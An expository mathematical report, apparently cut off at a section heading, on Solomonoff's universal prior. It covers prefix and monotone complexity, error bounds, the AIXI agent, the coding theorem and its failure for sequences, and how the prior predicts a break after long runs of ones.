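# How accurately the universal prior predicts simple patterns, and what its errors do to idealised agents

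## What the universal prior is and what it guarantees

The universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s as a general answer to the problem of induction, which is how to predict what will come next from what one has seen so far. If a universal computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin flips, the universal prior of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence.

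The coin flips generate the program rather than the output, and this makes learning possible. If they generated the output directly, a million ones would have probability 2^(−1,000,000), and after any run of ones the next bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so past bits would not help predict it. But suppose some 50-bit program prints ones forever. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−50), about one in 10^15, which is 2^(999,950) times the probability above. Regular sequences have short programs, so they receive high probability without anyone having to list the regularities in advance.

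Solomonoff studied physics at Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, according to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) presented the universal prior as one of four models of induction. He gave few rigorous results and was unsure whether all four models were equivalent. A theorem from 1978 made the theory respectable. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that the theory has lately regained some visibility because researchers keep citing it as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal induction. How far that claim is justified depends on what the theory guarantees, and stating the guarantee requires some definitions.

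### The reference machine and two kinds of complexity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other if its input starts with a description of that machine. All program lengths and probabilities are relative to one universal machine, which is fixed at the outset and called the reference machine. Choosing a different reference machine changes the lengths by at most a constant.

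The machine reads its program from left to right on a one-way tape, works on a second tape where it can move back and forth, and writes its output on a third, where it can never erase. Computer scientists call such a machine monotone because more input can only lengthen the output. A program need not halt, so one that prints the digits of π for ever is allowed.

The machine has no separate marker for the end of a program, so the program itself must carry that information. Programs that do this are called self-delimiting, and none of them is the beginning of another. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang describes a standard way to make any string self-delimiting. First write the length of its length in ones, then a zero, then the length, then the string. With lengths in ordinary binary, the five-bit string 10110 becomes 1110 101 10110. The machine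 counts three ones, reads the next three bits after the zero to get the length, five, then reads five more bits and stops. The overhead is seven bits for this string, but only 21 for a string of 1,000 bits. A run of coin flips can begin with at most one self-delimiting program, so the sum of 2^(−length) over all such programs cannot exceed 1. This bound, called Kraft's inequality, allows program lengths to be turned into probabilities.

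Two measures of complexity follow. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whether or not it halts. (Strictly, K needs a machine that halts on self-delimiting inputs and Km needs a monotone one. One can derive both from the same universal machine at the cost of a constant.)

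The two measures are close for complicated strings but differ for very regular ones, and this difference causes much of what goes wrong with the universal prior on simple sequences. Let 1^n be a run of n ones. The program "print 1 for ever" works for every n, so Km(1^n) never rises above a fixed constant. A program that prints exactly n ones and then halts must contain the number n in some form, so K(1^n) equals K(n), the complexity of the number, up to a constant. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the usual upper bound on K(n), which is log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. For numbers around a million, this bound is about 28.6 bits plus the constant. Most numbers of that size need at least 20 bits or so, though a few, such as 2^20, need far fewer.

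### From programs to probabilities

The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the reference machine, fed fair coin flips, prints an output that begins with x. To write it as a sum one has to avoid counting the same coin flips twice: if a program p prints x, then p followed by any further bits prints x as well. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, therefore counts only those programs that stop producing x when one drops their last bit. These are the minimal programs for x. A run of coin flips starts with a given program p of length ℓ(p) with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), and so

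M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Hutter reaches the same quantity by counting. He pads all programs to a common length l and finds the fraction of the 2^l programs that print something beginning with x. As l grows, this fraction rises towards M(x).

The related discrete universal prior, m(x), is the probability that the machine prints exactly x and halts, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the self-delimiting programs p that do this. The sum of m over all finite strings is at most 1. The sum of M is at most 1 over the strings of any single length, but it can exceed 1 across lengths, because a sequence that begins with 111 also begins with 11 and with 1, and so is counted at each length.

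To predict with M one takes a ratio. If x is what has appeared so far, the probability that the symbol a comes next is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

A toy machine, far too simple to be universal, illustrates the ratio. It prints ones for ever if its input starts with 0, and zeros for ever if it starts with 10. If the input starts with 110, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output. If it starts with 111, the machine prints a single 1 and then runs for ever without printing anything else. Two minimal programs produce output that starts with 111: the one-bit program 0, with probability 1/2, and the copying program followed by 111, with probability 1/64. The total is 33/64. For 1111 it is 1/2 + 1/128, or 65/128. So after three ones the toy prior gives another one a probability of 65/66, about 98.5%. If a zero comes instead, only the copying program still fits the data, and each later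 bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is Bayesian updating, in which programs that contradict the data drop out and the rest keep their relative weights.

M is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to the two continuations of a sequence x can sum to less than the probability of x: M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x). In the toy machine, after a single 1, the probability of another 1 is 17/22 and the probability of a 0 is 1/22. The remaining 4/22 is the probability that no more symbols follow, and it comes from the silent program. For every x, a universal machine has some programs that output x and then nothing more, so some probability is always missing. Many theorems use the normalised prior, which rescales M at each step so that the probabilities of the next symbol sum to one.

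Most of the universal prior's guarantees follow from a property called dominance. For every computable distribution ρ there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·ρ(x) for every sequence x, however long. This holds because some program of about K(ρ) bits turns further coin flips into a sample from ρ. The machine reads that program with probability of about 2^(−K(ρ)), and from then on it prints x with probability ρ(x). So c can be 2^(−K(ρ)) up to a constant factor. If ρ takes 50 bits to describe, M(x) is never less than roughly 10^(−15) times ρ(x), and this factor is the same at the tenth symbol as at the ten-billionth. Dominance bounds the probability of whole sequences, but it gives no comparable lower bound on the probability of any single next symbol.

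One can also read M as a Bayesian mixture, hence the word "prior". A Bayesian gives each hypothesis in a class a weight and predicts with the weighted average. Solomonoff wanted the class of all computable distributions, which no program can list. Leonid Levin widened it slightly to all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, a class that can be listed. Hutter gives each member ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and the resulting mixture equals M up to a constant factor. Lang weights ν by the probability that coin flips begin with some description of it, which makes the equality exact. The two sets of weights can differ widely on individual hypotheses, even though the mixtures agree up to a constant factor. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, contains a theorem that a clever choice of machines makes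 the equality exact for the weights 2^(−K(ν)) too. Lang is unsure whether anything but convenience could justify such a choice.

No program can compute M, but one can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's share when it prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but in general there is no way to tell how far below M(x) it still is. The prediction M(a | x) is harder to approximate, because its estimate is a quotient of two such estimates and can be too high or too low.

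### The total error bound

Suppose that the sequence x₁x₂x₃… is computable, so that some program prints all of it. Call 1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) the error at step t: the probability that M withholds from the symbol that actually comes. Then the errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to a finite number:

Σₜ [1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)] ≤ Km(x₁x₂x₃…) · ln 2.

The proof takes three steps and uses nothing beyond the definitions.

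The inequality 1 − z ≤ −ln z holds for any number z between 0 and 1. If z is the probability that M gave to the right symbol at step t, the left side is the error at that step and the right side is −ln M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁). The sum of the first n errors is therefore at most the sum of the first n of these logarithmic terms.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of a product whose factors are M(x₁…xₜ) divided by M(x₁…xₜ₋₁). Everything in the product cancels except M(x₁…xₙ) in the numerator and M of the empty sequence, which is 1, in the denominator. The first n errors therefore sum to at most −ln M(x₁…xₙ).

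Finally, let p be the shortest program that prints the whole sequence, with length Km. Either p or some initial part of it is a minimal program for x₁…xₙ, so it contributes at least 2^(−Km) to the sum that defines M. All other contributions are positive, so M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−Km), and −ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ Km · ln 2. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum.

We can check this by hand on the toy machine. The shortest program for an endless run of ones has length 1, so the bound is ln 2, or 0.69. The actual errors are 0.31, 0.23, 0.03, 0.015 and so on, which add up to 0.60. The gap comes from replacing −ln z by 1 − z, since the two differ noticeably only where the errors are large.

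If the shortest program for a sequence has 100 bits, the errors of M add up to at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3, over the whole infinite sequence. This total limits the number of bad predictions. If the error exceeds ε on N occasions, those errors alone add up to more than N·ε, so N is less than Km · ln 2 / ε, where Km is the length of the shortest program in bits. The logarithms give a slightly tighter bound. Each error of at least ε adds at least −ln(1 − ε) to the total of the negative logarithms, which is also at most 69.3, so N is at most 69.3 / (−ln(1 − ε)).

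| Size of error, at least | Occasions at most, from the sum of errors | Occasions at most, from the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 693 | 657 |
| 0.01 | 6,931 | 6,896 |

The second row can be read as a limit on lost bets. Someone who always bets on the symbol that M favours can lose a bet on a binary sequence only when M gave the actual symbol a probability of one half or less. Each lost bet uses up at least one bit of the program's length, so they lose at most 100 bets in total on a sequence generated by a 100-bit program.

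No other predictor could improve on this by much. Consider all sequences that start with k arbitrary bits and continue with zeros forever. Averaged over the 2^k possible beginnings, any predictor has an error of at least one half at each of the first k steps, so its total error is at least k/2. Each of these sequences has a program of about k bits plus a logarithmic overhead, so the bound on M's total error is only slightly above 0.69k. Another predictor could therefore reduce the average total error by at most a factor of about 1.4.

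### Sources that are themselves random

When a sequence is not fully determined but is generated by a computable distribution μ, such as that of a coin with a computable bias, the right benchmark is the probability that μ gives to the next symbol. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, which he restates in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, covers this case for binary sequences and the normalised prior. It bounds the squared difference between the prior's probability and μ's, summed over all steps. The expected value of this sum under μ is at most ½ K(μ) ln 2, up to an additive constant. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 35 before the constant is added. Solomonoff credits Peter Gács with the proof for M without normalisation, where the constant is larger, and Hutter with the extension to any finite alphabet.

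The theorem bounds the sum of squared errors, but an error of 1/t at step t has a finite sum of squares and an infinite sum. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out infinitely many mistakes where a forecaster who knew μ would make only finitely many. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* rules this out by comparing two forecasters who guess each bit at random, one using the probabilities of the normalised prior and the other using those of μ. If the forecaster using μ expects to make E mistakes, the other expects to make fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit source again, and ignoring the constant, using the prior adds at most about 900 expected mistakes to 5,000 (18%), or about 26,400 to 5,000,000 (0.5%).

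Hutter's 2007 paper argues that no other weighting of hypotheses would have given better bounds than 2^(−K(ν)), as long as a short program can approximate the weights from below. Such weights define a code for hypotheses, and K is as short as any such code, up to the length of the program that defines that code. The paper also shows that M loses little when μ is not computable, as with a coin whose bias no program can calculate. A standard statistical method such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a one as (number of ones + 1) / (number of flips + 2), is computable, so M dominates it. The expected logarithmic loss of M then exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, the complexity of the rule times ln 2.

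### The bound is silent on when errors fall

All these theorems bound a sum, which constrains any particular term very little. Solomonoff concludes that the errors in individual bits must fall faster than 1/n, because the total does not depend on the length of the data. This follows if the errors decrease steadily, but not in general. Suppose a predictor has an error of 1/k² at step 2^k, for every positive integer k, and no error anywhere else. Its total error is about 1.64. Yet at step 2^20, after more than a million symbols, its error is 1/400, some 2,600 times larger than 1/n. The bound on total error does not exclude such a predictor, so it cannot rule out that M is one.

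Late errors can also be reasonable. A sequence of a billion ones followed by the text of a novel is computable, and any sensible predictor will make errors at step 1,000,000,001 and for some time afterwards. The bound does not distinguish these errors from those a predictor makes when it expects a change for no good reason in the middle of an endless run of ones. Hutter concedes that the total bounds suit someone who predicts continually and tracks their cumulative error, but that after a fixed number of observations they give no guarantee about the prediction of the next one.

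A partial remedy is to bound only the errors still to come. After n symbols, the expected future error is at most [K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)] · ln 2 up to a constant, where K(μ | x₁…xₙ) is the length of the shortest description of μ for someone who already has the data. (The error here is a squared distance between the square roots of the predicted and the true probabilities.) Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats a typical image of about a million bits. The total bound allows nearly a million errors, which is useless. After the first picture, the bound on future errors allows only a handful, because the whole sequence can then be described as "more of the same". This bound can therefore show that M has finished learning something large, but it can't do so for a run of ones, where there was hardly anything to learn and K(n) grows, for most n, as the run gets longer. Hutter mentions refinements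 that shrink this term, but they also bound a sum of errors.

### AIXI, an agent that plans with the prior

Turning a forecaster into an agent requires adding actions and a goal. Marcus Hutter did this with AIXI, an idealised agent that he set out at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Rathmanner and Hutter describe the idea behind AIXI as combining optimal inductive inference with optimal decision making.

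The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent chooses an action aₖ. The environment answers with an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, a number that the agent wants to be large. Together these make up the percept eₖ. Then the next cycle begins, up to some last cycle h. (Other versions run on without end and discount later rewards.)

AIXI does not know its environment. Its hypotheses are programs for the reference machine, as before, except that these programs take the agent's actions as a second input and print percepts in reply. Each percept may depend on the actions so far but not on actions still to come. A program q again has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), and it remains in play as long as it reproduces the actual percepts when it receives the actual actions. AIXI then chooses

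aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₕ} Σ_{eₕ} (rₖ + … + rₕ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over the programs q that print e₁…eₕ when they receive a₁…aₕ. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The sum over programs is the universal prior for one complete history of percepts, given the actions, and it multiplies the reward still to be had in that history. In front of it, sums and maxima alternate. The sums average over percepts, because the agent does not control them. The maxima pick the best action, because the agent does control those, and each maximum stands to the right of the sums over earlier percepts because the agent will have seen these by the time it has to act.

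A small example shows the effect of this alternation. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Only two programs remain. Under the first, lever B always gives 1, and under the second it always gives 0. The first program is one bit longer, so after rescaling it has weight 1/3 and the second has 2/3. With one cycle left, B's expected reward is 1/3 and A's is 1/2, so the agent pulls A. With three cycles left, pulling A every time gives 1.5. If the agent tries B first, then with probability 1/3 it finds that B gives 1 and collects 3 in total, and with probability 2/3 it gets nothing, switches to A and collects 1. The average is 1.67, so it tries B. The formula has no separate term for curiosity, and the agent explores because the later maxima can use what it learns from the first pull.

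If the first hypothesis's program were one bit longer, its weight would drop to 1/5, the value of trying B would drop to 1.4, and the agent would stay with A. AIXI's choices can therefore depend on the exact numbers in the universal prior in a way that a forecaster's running score does not. The total error bound applies to AIXI's percepts only along the history that its own actions produce, while the maxima in its decision rule also compare actions that it goes on to reject.

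## The coding theorem and the size of its errors

In the example of the two levers, one extra bit in the length of one program changed what the agent did. The theory of the universal prior seldom fixes program lengths that precisely. Its central result about finite strings is Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which connects the length of the shortest program for a string with the probability that a random program prints it:

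K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1).

The term O(1) is an error whose size stays below a constant for all strings x, and the constant depends on the reference machine. A string with probability 2^(−30) therefore has a shortest program of 30 bits, give or take the constant. The constant hardly matters for long and complicated strings, but it can make a numerical statement about a short string uninformative. The analogue of the coding theorem for sequences, with M in place of m and Km in place of K, is false.

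### How the proof turns probabilities into programs

Half of the theorem follows from the definition. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum that defines m(x), so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). Therefore −log₂ m(x) is at most K(x), with no additive constant.

The other half is harder, because it requires a program of about −log₂ m(x) bits for every x. The converse of Kraft's inequality helps here. If the numbers 2^(−ℓ) for a list of lengths ℓ add up to at most 1, there is a self-delimiting set of codewords with exactly those lengths. The proof matches each codeword with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions start with that codeword. The codeword 0 corresponds to the left half, and 10 to the third quarter. Two intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other. For lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, cutting intervals of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and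 1/8 from the left, largest first, gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

With a computable m we could now sort the strings by probability and cut a piece for each. But, as with M, a program can only approximate m(x) from below. It may find that m(x) exceeds 1/64 and later that m(x) exceeds 1/32. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) therefore treats the proof as a problem of memory allocation, in which requests for segments of memory arrive one at a time. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, uses this allocation:

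1. List all pairs (x, k) for which 2^(−k) < m(x), in the order in which they come to light.
2. For each pair, cut the next free interval of length 2^(−k−1) from the left and assign it to x.
3. Inside each interval, find the largest piece that belongs to a single codeword, and let that codeword stand for x.

The intervals fit into the available space. For a given x, the numbers 2^(−k) on the list form a geometric series with a sum below 2m(x). Each interval is half as long as its number, so the intervals for x have a total length below m(x), and those for all strings together have a total length below 1.

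The codewords are also short enough. The smallest k listed for x satisfies 2^(−k) ≥ m(x)/2, so its interval has length at least m(x)/4, and the largest codeword piece inside it is at least a quarter as long as the interval. So x has a codeword of at most −log₂ m(x) + 4 bits. For example, if m(x) is 0.09, then −log₂ m(x) is about 3.5 and the smallest k is 4, because 0.09 lies between 1/16 and 1/8. Eventually x gets an interval of length 1/32. Any interval of that length contains a codeword piece of length 1/64, so x has a codeword of at most six bits.

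To decode a codeword, a program reruns the allocation from the start until it reaches the interval that contains the codeword's piece, then prints the string that interval belongs to. The reference machine can run this decoder if its input starts with the decoder's description, which takes a fixed number of bits, s. Hence K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 4 + s, where s depends on how compactly the decoder can be written for that machine.

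The theorem implies that a string with many long programs must also have a short one, which Gács remarks was not obvious in advance. Suppose that 2^30 different programs of 50 bits each print x. Together they contribute 2^(−20) to m(x), so x has a program of about 20 bits plus the constant. This program consists of the decoder and an address in the allocation. The address is short because the many long programs give x a large interval.

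Gács also counts the programs of length n that print x. There are 2^(n − K(x, n)) of them, up to a constant factor, where K(x, n) is the complexity of x and n as a pair. The length of a shortest program for x can be read off the program itself, so when n = K(x) the pair is no more complex than x alone, up to a constant. The number of shortest programs therefore has an upper bound that is the same for every string. There are about 2^20 programs for x that are 20 bits longer than the shortest, again up to a constant factor. Each has about a millionth of the weight of a shortest program, so together they weigh about as much as one shortest program. The sum m(x) can thus be several times its largest term, and the theorem bounds this multiple without giving its value.

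### What the constant does to short strings

An uncertainty of c bits in a program's length corresponds to a factor of 2^c in probability, so 10 bits correspond to a factor of 1,024. A string of a million random bits has a complexity slightly above a million, and an uncertainty of 10 bits is only about 0.001 per cent of that. For a string of complexity 10, the same uncertainty means the complexity could be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the probability anywhere from 1 to less than one in a million.

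Part of the uncertainty comes from the decoder in the proof. The rest comes from the choice of reference machine, which can change which of two short strings is more probable. We can build two machines, A and B, from any universal machine V for self-delimiting programs. If the first bit of its input is 0, machine A prints 0000 and halts. If the first bit is 1, it runs V on the remaining bits and prints the result. Machine B does the same, except that it prints 0110 when the first bit is 0. As an illustration, V might give 0000 a probability of 2^(−8) and 0110 a probability of 2^(−10).

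| Machine | Probability of 0000 | Probability of 0110 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.0039 | 0.00098 | 4 : 1 |
| A | 0.502 | 0.00049 | 1,028 : 1 |
| B | 0.0020 | 0.5005 | 1 : 256 |

All three machines are universal, since A and B can run any program for V with one extra bit. Whether 0000 is more probable than 0110 therefore depends as much on the machine as on the strings. The reversal works for any V and any two strings, because V cannot give either string a probability of 1.

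Changing the machine cannot reverse a large enough difference in complexity. If each of two machines can simulate the other with at most 100 extra bits, they agree on the order of any two strings whose complexities differ by more than 200 bits. A million zeros will be simpler than a million random bits on both machines. But the guarantee covers hardly any comparisons between strings of ten or twenty bits, the range in which people run small machines to estimate m numerically.

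The constant can matter even when a string is long. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, by Müller, gives the example of a string s produced by a million coin tosses. With high probability, a universal machine with a simple design, U_nice, has no short program for s and so assigns it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is a single 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and behaves like U_nice. It assigns s a probability above one half. Most people would say that 2^(−1,000,000) is the better answer, but both machines are universal.

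### Müller's search for a machine-independent probability

Müller tried to formalise this preference. Simulating U_nice on U_bad takes one bit, while simulating U_bad on U_nice takes all million bits of s. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate. If so, one could weight every universal machine by how easily the others emulate it, and define a string's probability as the weighted average of the probabilities the machines assign to it.

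To find the weights, he considers a random walk on machines. Once U_bad has read a 1, it treats the rest of its input exactly as U_nice would, so reading the 1 has in effect turned U_bad into U_nice. Similarly, every bit turns a machine into some machine, possibly itself. The walk starts at any universal machine and proceeds by feeding in random bits one by one, avoiding any bit that would lead to a non-universal machine. (At least one of the two bits always leads to a universal machine.) If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, U_nice should come up often and U_bad hardly ever, and those frequencies could serve as the weights.

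Müller proves that no such frequencies exist. He constructs an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. Each Mᵢ is universal, because a run of zeros leads to the ordinary machine, so the definition does not exclude it. A random walk moves from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities, 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of following the series for ever. The frequency of every machine tends to zero, which leaves no weights to average with.

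One could exclude such runaway machines by admitting only a smaller set of machines. In Müller's example, one fixes a word u of at least two bits and a universal machine U, and admits only machines that turn into U whenever u appears in their input. Random bits contain u repeatedly, so the walk keeps returning to U and stable frequencies exist. But these frequencies still depend on the arbitrary choice of u and U.

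A second proof explains why this keeps happening. It uses a computable relabelling of strings, which gives each string a new name so that every string is the new name of exactly one string. Applying it to the output of every machine preserves the emulation relations, so when C turns into D on reading a bit, the relabelled C turns into the relabelled D. The set of all universal machines contains the relabelled version of each of its members. So if this set had stable weights, every string would have the same probability as its new name. Repeated relabelling can reach infinitely many strings from any given one, and these would all have to be equally probable. Their probabilities would then have a finite sum only if they were all zero.

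In a smaller set, some of this symmetry can help. If every machine in the set has a counterpart that inverts all its output bits, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability, which removes one arbitrary preference. But relabelling all the members of any set with stable frequencies yields another such set, and nothing in the construction favours the original.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. In his example, two people describe the state of a box of gas as a string. One writes the particles' positions first and the other writes their velocities first, and the same state has a different complexity in each format. This is an informal argument. Treating some formats as more natural than others would require a standard of naturalness from outside the theory, and for short strings that standard would have to be very fine. A tiny program that swaps 0000 and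 0110 and leaves all other strings alone turns any machine that favours one of them into a machine that favours the other.

### Sequences, where the theorem fails

A forecaster uses M, and the matching complexity is Km. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the order

−log₂ M(x) ≤ Km(x) ≤ K(x).

The left-hand inequality holds for the same reason as the easy half of the coding theorem. Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log₂ M(x) differ by at most a constant, as K(x) and −log₂ m(x) do. He could prove only that they agree to within about the logarithm of the length of x.

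The logarithmic bound follows from the allocation described above. Fix a length n. The values of M(x) for all strings of that length add up to at most 1, and a program that knows n can approximate them from below. The allocation then gives each x of length n a codeword of −log₂ M(x) bits plus a constant. To tell the machine what n is, one puts a self-delimiting program for n in front of the codeword, which takes K(n) bits. Therefore

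Km(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + K(n) + O(1).

The program for n is often unnecessary, as it is for a run of n ones. If the conjecture were true, some program could always avoid this extra length, up to a constant.

Péter Gács refuted the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983), using a game between two players called User and Server. They share a memory, again pictured as the interval from 0 to 1. User requests memory for various strings in instalments, and Server allocates it and can never take it back. Each string must get a reasonable part of its memory in one piece, because a program of ℓ bits corresponds to an unbroken piece of length 2^(−ℓ), so a short program needs a long piece.

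If the strings are unrelated, Server has a simple strategy. Each time the demand for x doubles, Server gives x a new piece of memory twice as long as the previous one and abandons the old piece. The abandoned pieces add up to less than the newest one, so at least half of the memory given to x is in one piece. The proof of the coding theorem relies on the same geometric series.

For sequences, the strings are nested, so memory that prints 0110 also counts as memory for 011, 01 and 0. User can therefore raise the demand for 01 indirectly, by asking for a little more memory for one continuation of 01 after another, which leaves 01 with plenty of memory in many small pieces. Server can reserve a large piece for 01 in advance, but the piece will fill up only if User keeps requesting memory for continuations of 01, and User can see the reservation and turn to a different string. The same waste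 can occur at every level of nesting. User has the advantage because Server must commit memory before it knows which continuations will need it.

To turn the game into a theorem about programs, let the reference machine play Server. Its programs are the memory, and their output can't be erased. Another program tracks the machine's output and computes User's requests. These requests define a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and M dominates every such semimeasure. M is therefore high on the strings where User wins, although no single program for them is correspondingly short. The probability is spread over many longer programs. For finite strings, such programs can always be combined into a short one, but here that isn't always possible.

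According to Adam Day's *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009), Gács showed that the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function for infinitely many binary strings. This function tends to infinity, but in its usual form it stays below 5 for any string length that anyone could write down. Day raised the lower bound to the order of log log n for strings of n bits. For a million bits, log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3. The largest gap for binary strings of length n therefore lies between the order of log log n and the order of log n.

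An earlier version of Hutter's paper, *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, derives a larger gap from Gács's work, at least log₂ n for infinitely many strings. It starts from a theorem of Gács that any upper bound g(n) on the gap must be at least K(n) up to a constant, if g never decreases and a program can approximate it from above. Suppose the gap were at least log₂ n for only finitely many strings. Then log₂ n plus a constant would be such a bound, so K(n) could exceed log₂ n by at most a constant. The sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n would then be at least a fixed multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, and this contradicts Kraft's inequality. The argument is sound, but it starts from a stronger theorem than the one Day credits to Gács for binary strings. This is probably because Gács's stronger theorem concerns sequences over an unlimited alphabet, where User has more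 continuations to choose from at each step.

### Where the two quantities do agree

Gács's strings are real, but ordinary sources hardly ever produce them. If a program can compute the probabilities of a source μ, then

Km(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + O(1).

Here Server knows from the start how much room each continuation will need. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 between the strings 0 and 1 in proportion to their probabilities under μ, then keeps dividing each part in the same way. The part for x has length μ(x) and contains the parts for all continuations of x. To decode, the machine reads the program bit by bit and prints each symbol as soon as the bits read so far determine it.

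If a coin shows 1 three quarters of the time, a particular record of 100 flips with 75 ones has probability (3/4)^75 · (1/4)^25, or about 2^(−81.1). A program can therefore print the record using about 83 bits plus a description of the coin and the decoder, while copying it out would take 100 bits plus a constant. *Algorithmic randomness and monotone complexity on product space* (2009) has a similar bound for pairs of sequences.

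This bound keeps Km from being much larger than −log₂ μ, and on typical data from μ, −log₂ M cannot be much smaller than −log₂ μ. The ratio M(x)/μ(x) starts at 1, and its expected value never rises as the sequence grows. By a standard inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 2^k is at most 2^(−k). If it never does, the gap between Km and −log₂ M is at most K(μ) + k, up to a constant, at every length. For k = 10, this holds with a probability of more than 99.9%. Under every computable source, the probability that the gap grows without limit along a sequence is zero.

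If a 50-bit program prints an entire computable sequence, both Km and −log₂ M lie between 0 and 50 at every length, and so does the gap between them. The gap therefore stays bounded on simple patterns, even though Levin's conjecture fails in general. But 50 bits correspond to a factor of about 10^15 in probability. A forecaster divides the probability of one string by that of another, so even a bounded gap can distort a prediction if it changes from one symbol to the next.

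## What the prior predicts after a long run of identical symbols

After a run of n ones, the universal prior gives a zero the probability M(0|1^n) = M(1^n 0) / M(1^n), where 1^n 0 is the run followed by a zero. This break probability is the chance that the pattern fails at the next step. The denominator falls from 1 towards a positive limit, because a short program prints ones for ever, and it soon changes little. The numerator varies greatly and unevenly with n.

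Hutter proved that the break probability equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. K(n) tends to rise with n, but it drops sharply at numbers with short descriptions, which this report calls simple numbers and Hutter calls magic numbers. One example is 2^20 (1,048,576), which a program can compute from the number 20. M therefore gives a zero a much higher probability after exactly 2^20 ones than after most other runs of about a million ones.

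### Why the break probability follows K(n)

The lower bound on M(0|1^n) comes from a single program that prints n ones and then a zero. It consists of a shortest description of n and a fixed set of instructions, so its length is K(n) + c bits for some constant c, and it contributes 2^(−K(n)−c) to M(1^n 0). Dividing M(1^n 0) by M(1^n) gives M(0|1^n). Since M(1^n) is at most 1, the division cannot make the result smaller, so M(0|1^n) is at least 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(n)).

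For the upper bound, consider the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each has its only zero at the end, so none of them is the beginning of another, and the machine's output can start with at most one of them. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1:

M(0) + M(10) + M(110) + M(1110) + … ≤ 1.

The values M(1^n 0) form a set of probabilities for the numbers n = 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and a program can approximate each of them from below. For any such set, the allocation in the proof of the coding theorem gives each n a codeword, here of −log₂ M(1^n 0) bits plus a constant. K(n) exceeds the length of that codeword by at most another constant, so M(1^n 0) is at most C · 2^(−K(n)) for some constant C. M(1^n) never falls below 2^(−Km), where Km is taken for the endless run of ones, so dividing by M(1^n) to get the probability of a 0 after n ones changes only the constant.

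The probability M assigns to a break at position n cannot be much lower than 2^(−K(n)), because a program of about K(n) bits produces that break. It cannot be much higher either, because a high probability for the break would yield a short description of n.

The break probability is small for typical n. The usual upper bound on K(n) implies that it is at least 1/(n · (log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor. Kraft's inequality implies that 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n for most n, with the share of exceptions among the first N numbers tending to zero as N grows. At n = 2^20, 1/(n · (log₂ n)²) is 2.4·10^(−9) and 1/n is 9.5·10^(−7). Kraft's inequality also implies that at most 2^b numbers have a complexity of b bits or less, so 2^(−K(n)) reaches 1/1,024 for at most 1,024 values of n in the whole infinite run.

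### A toy prior with numbers

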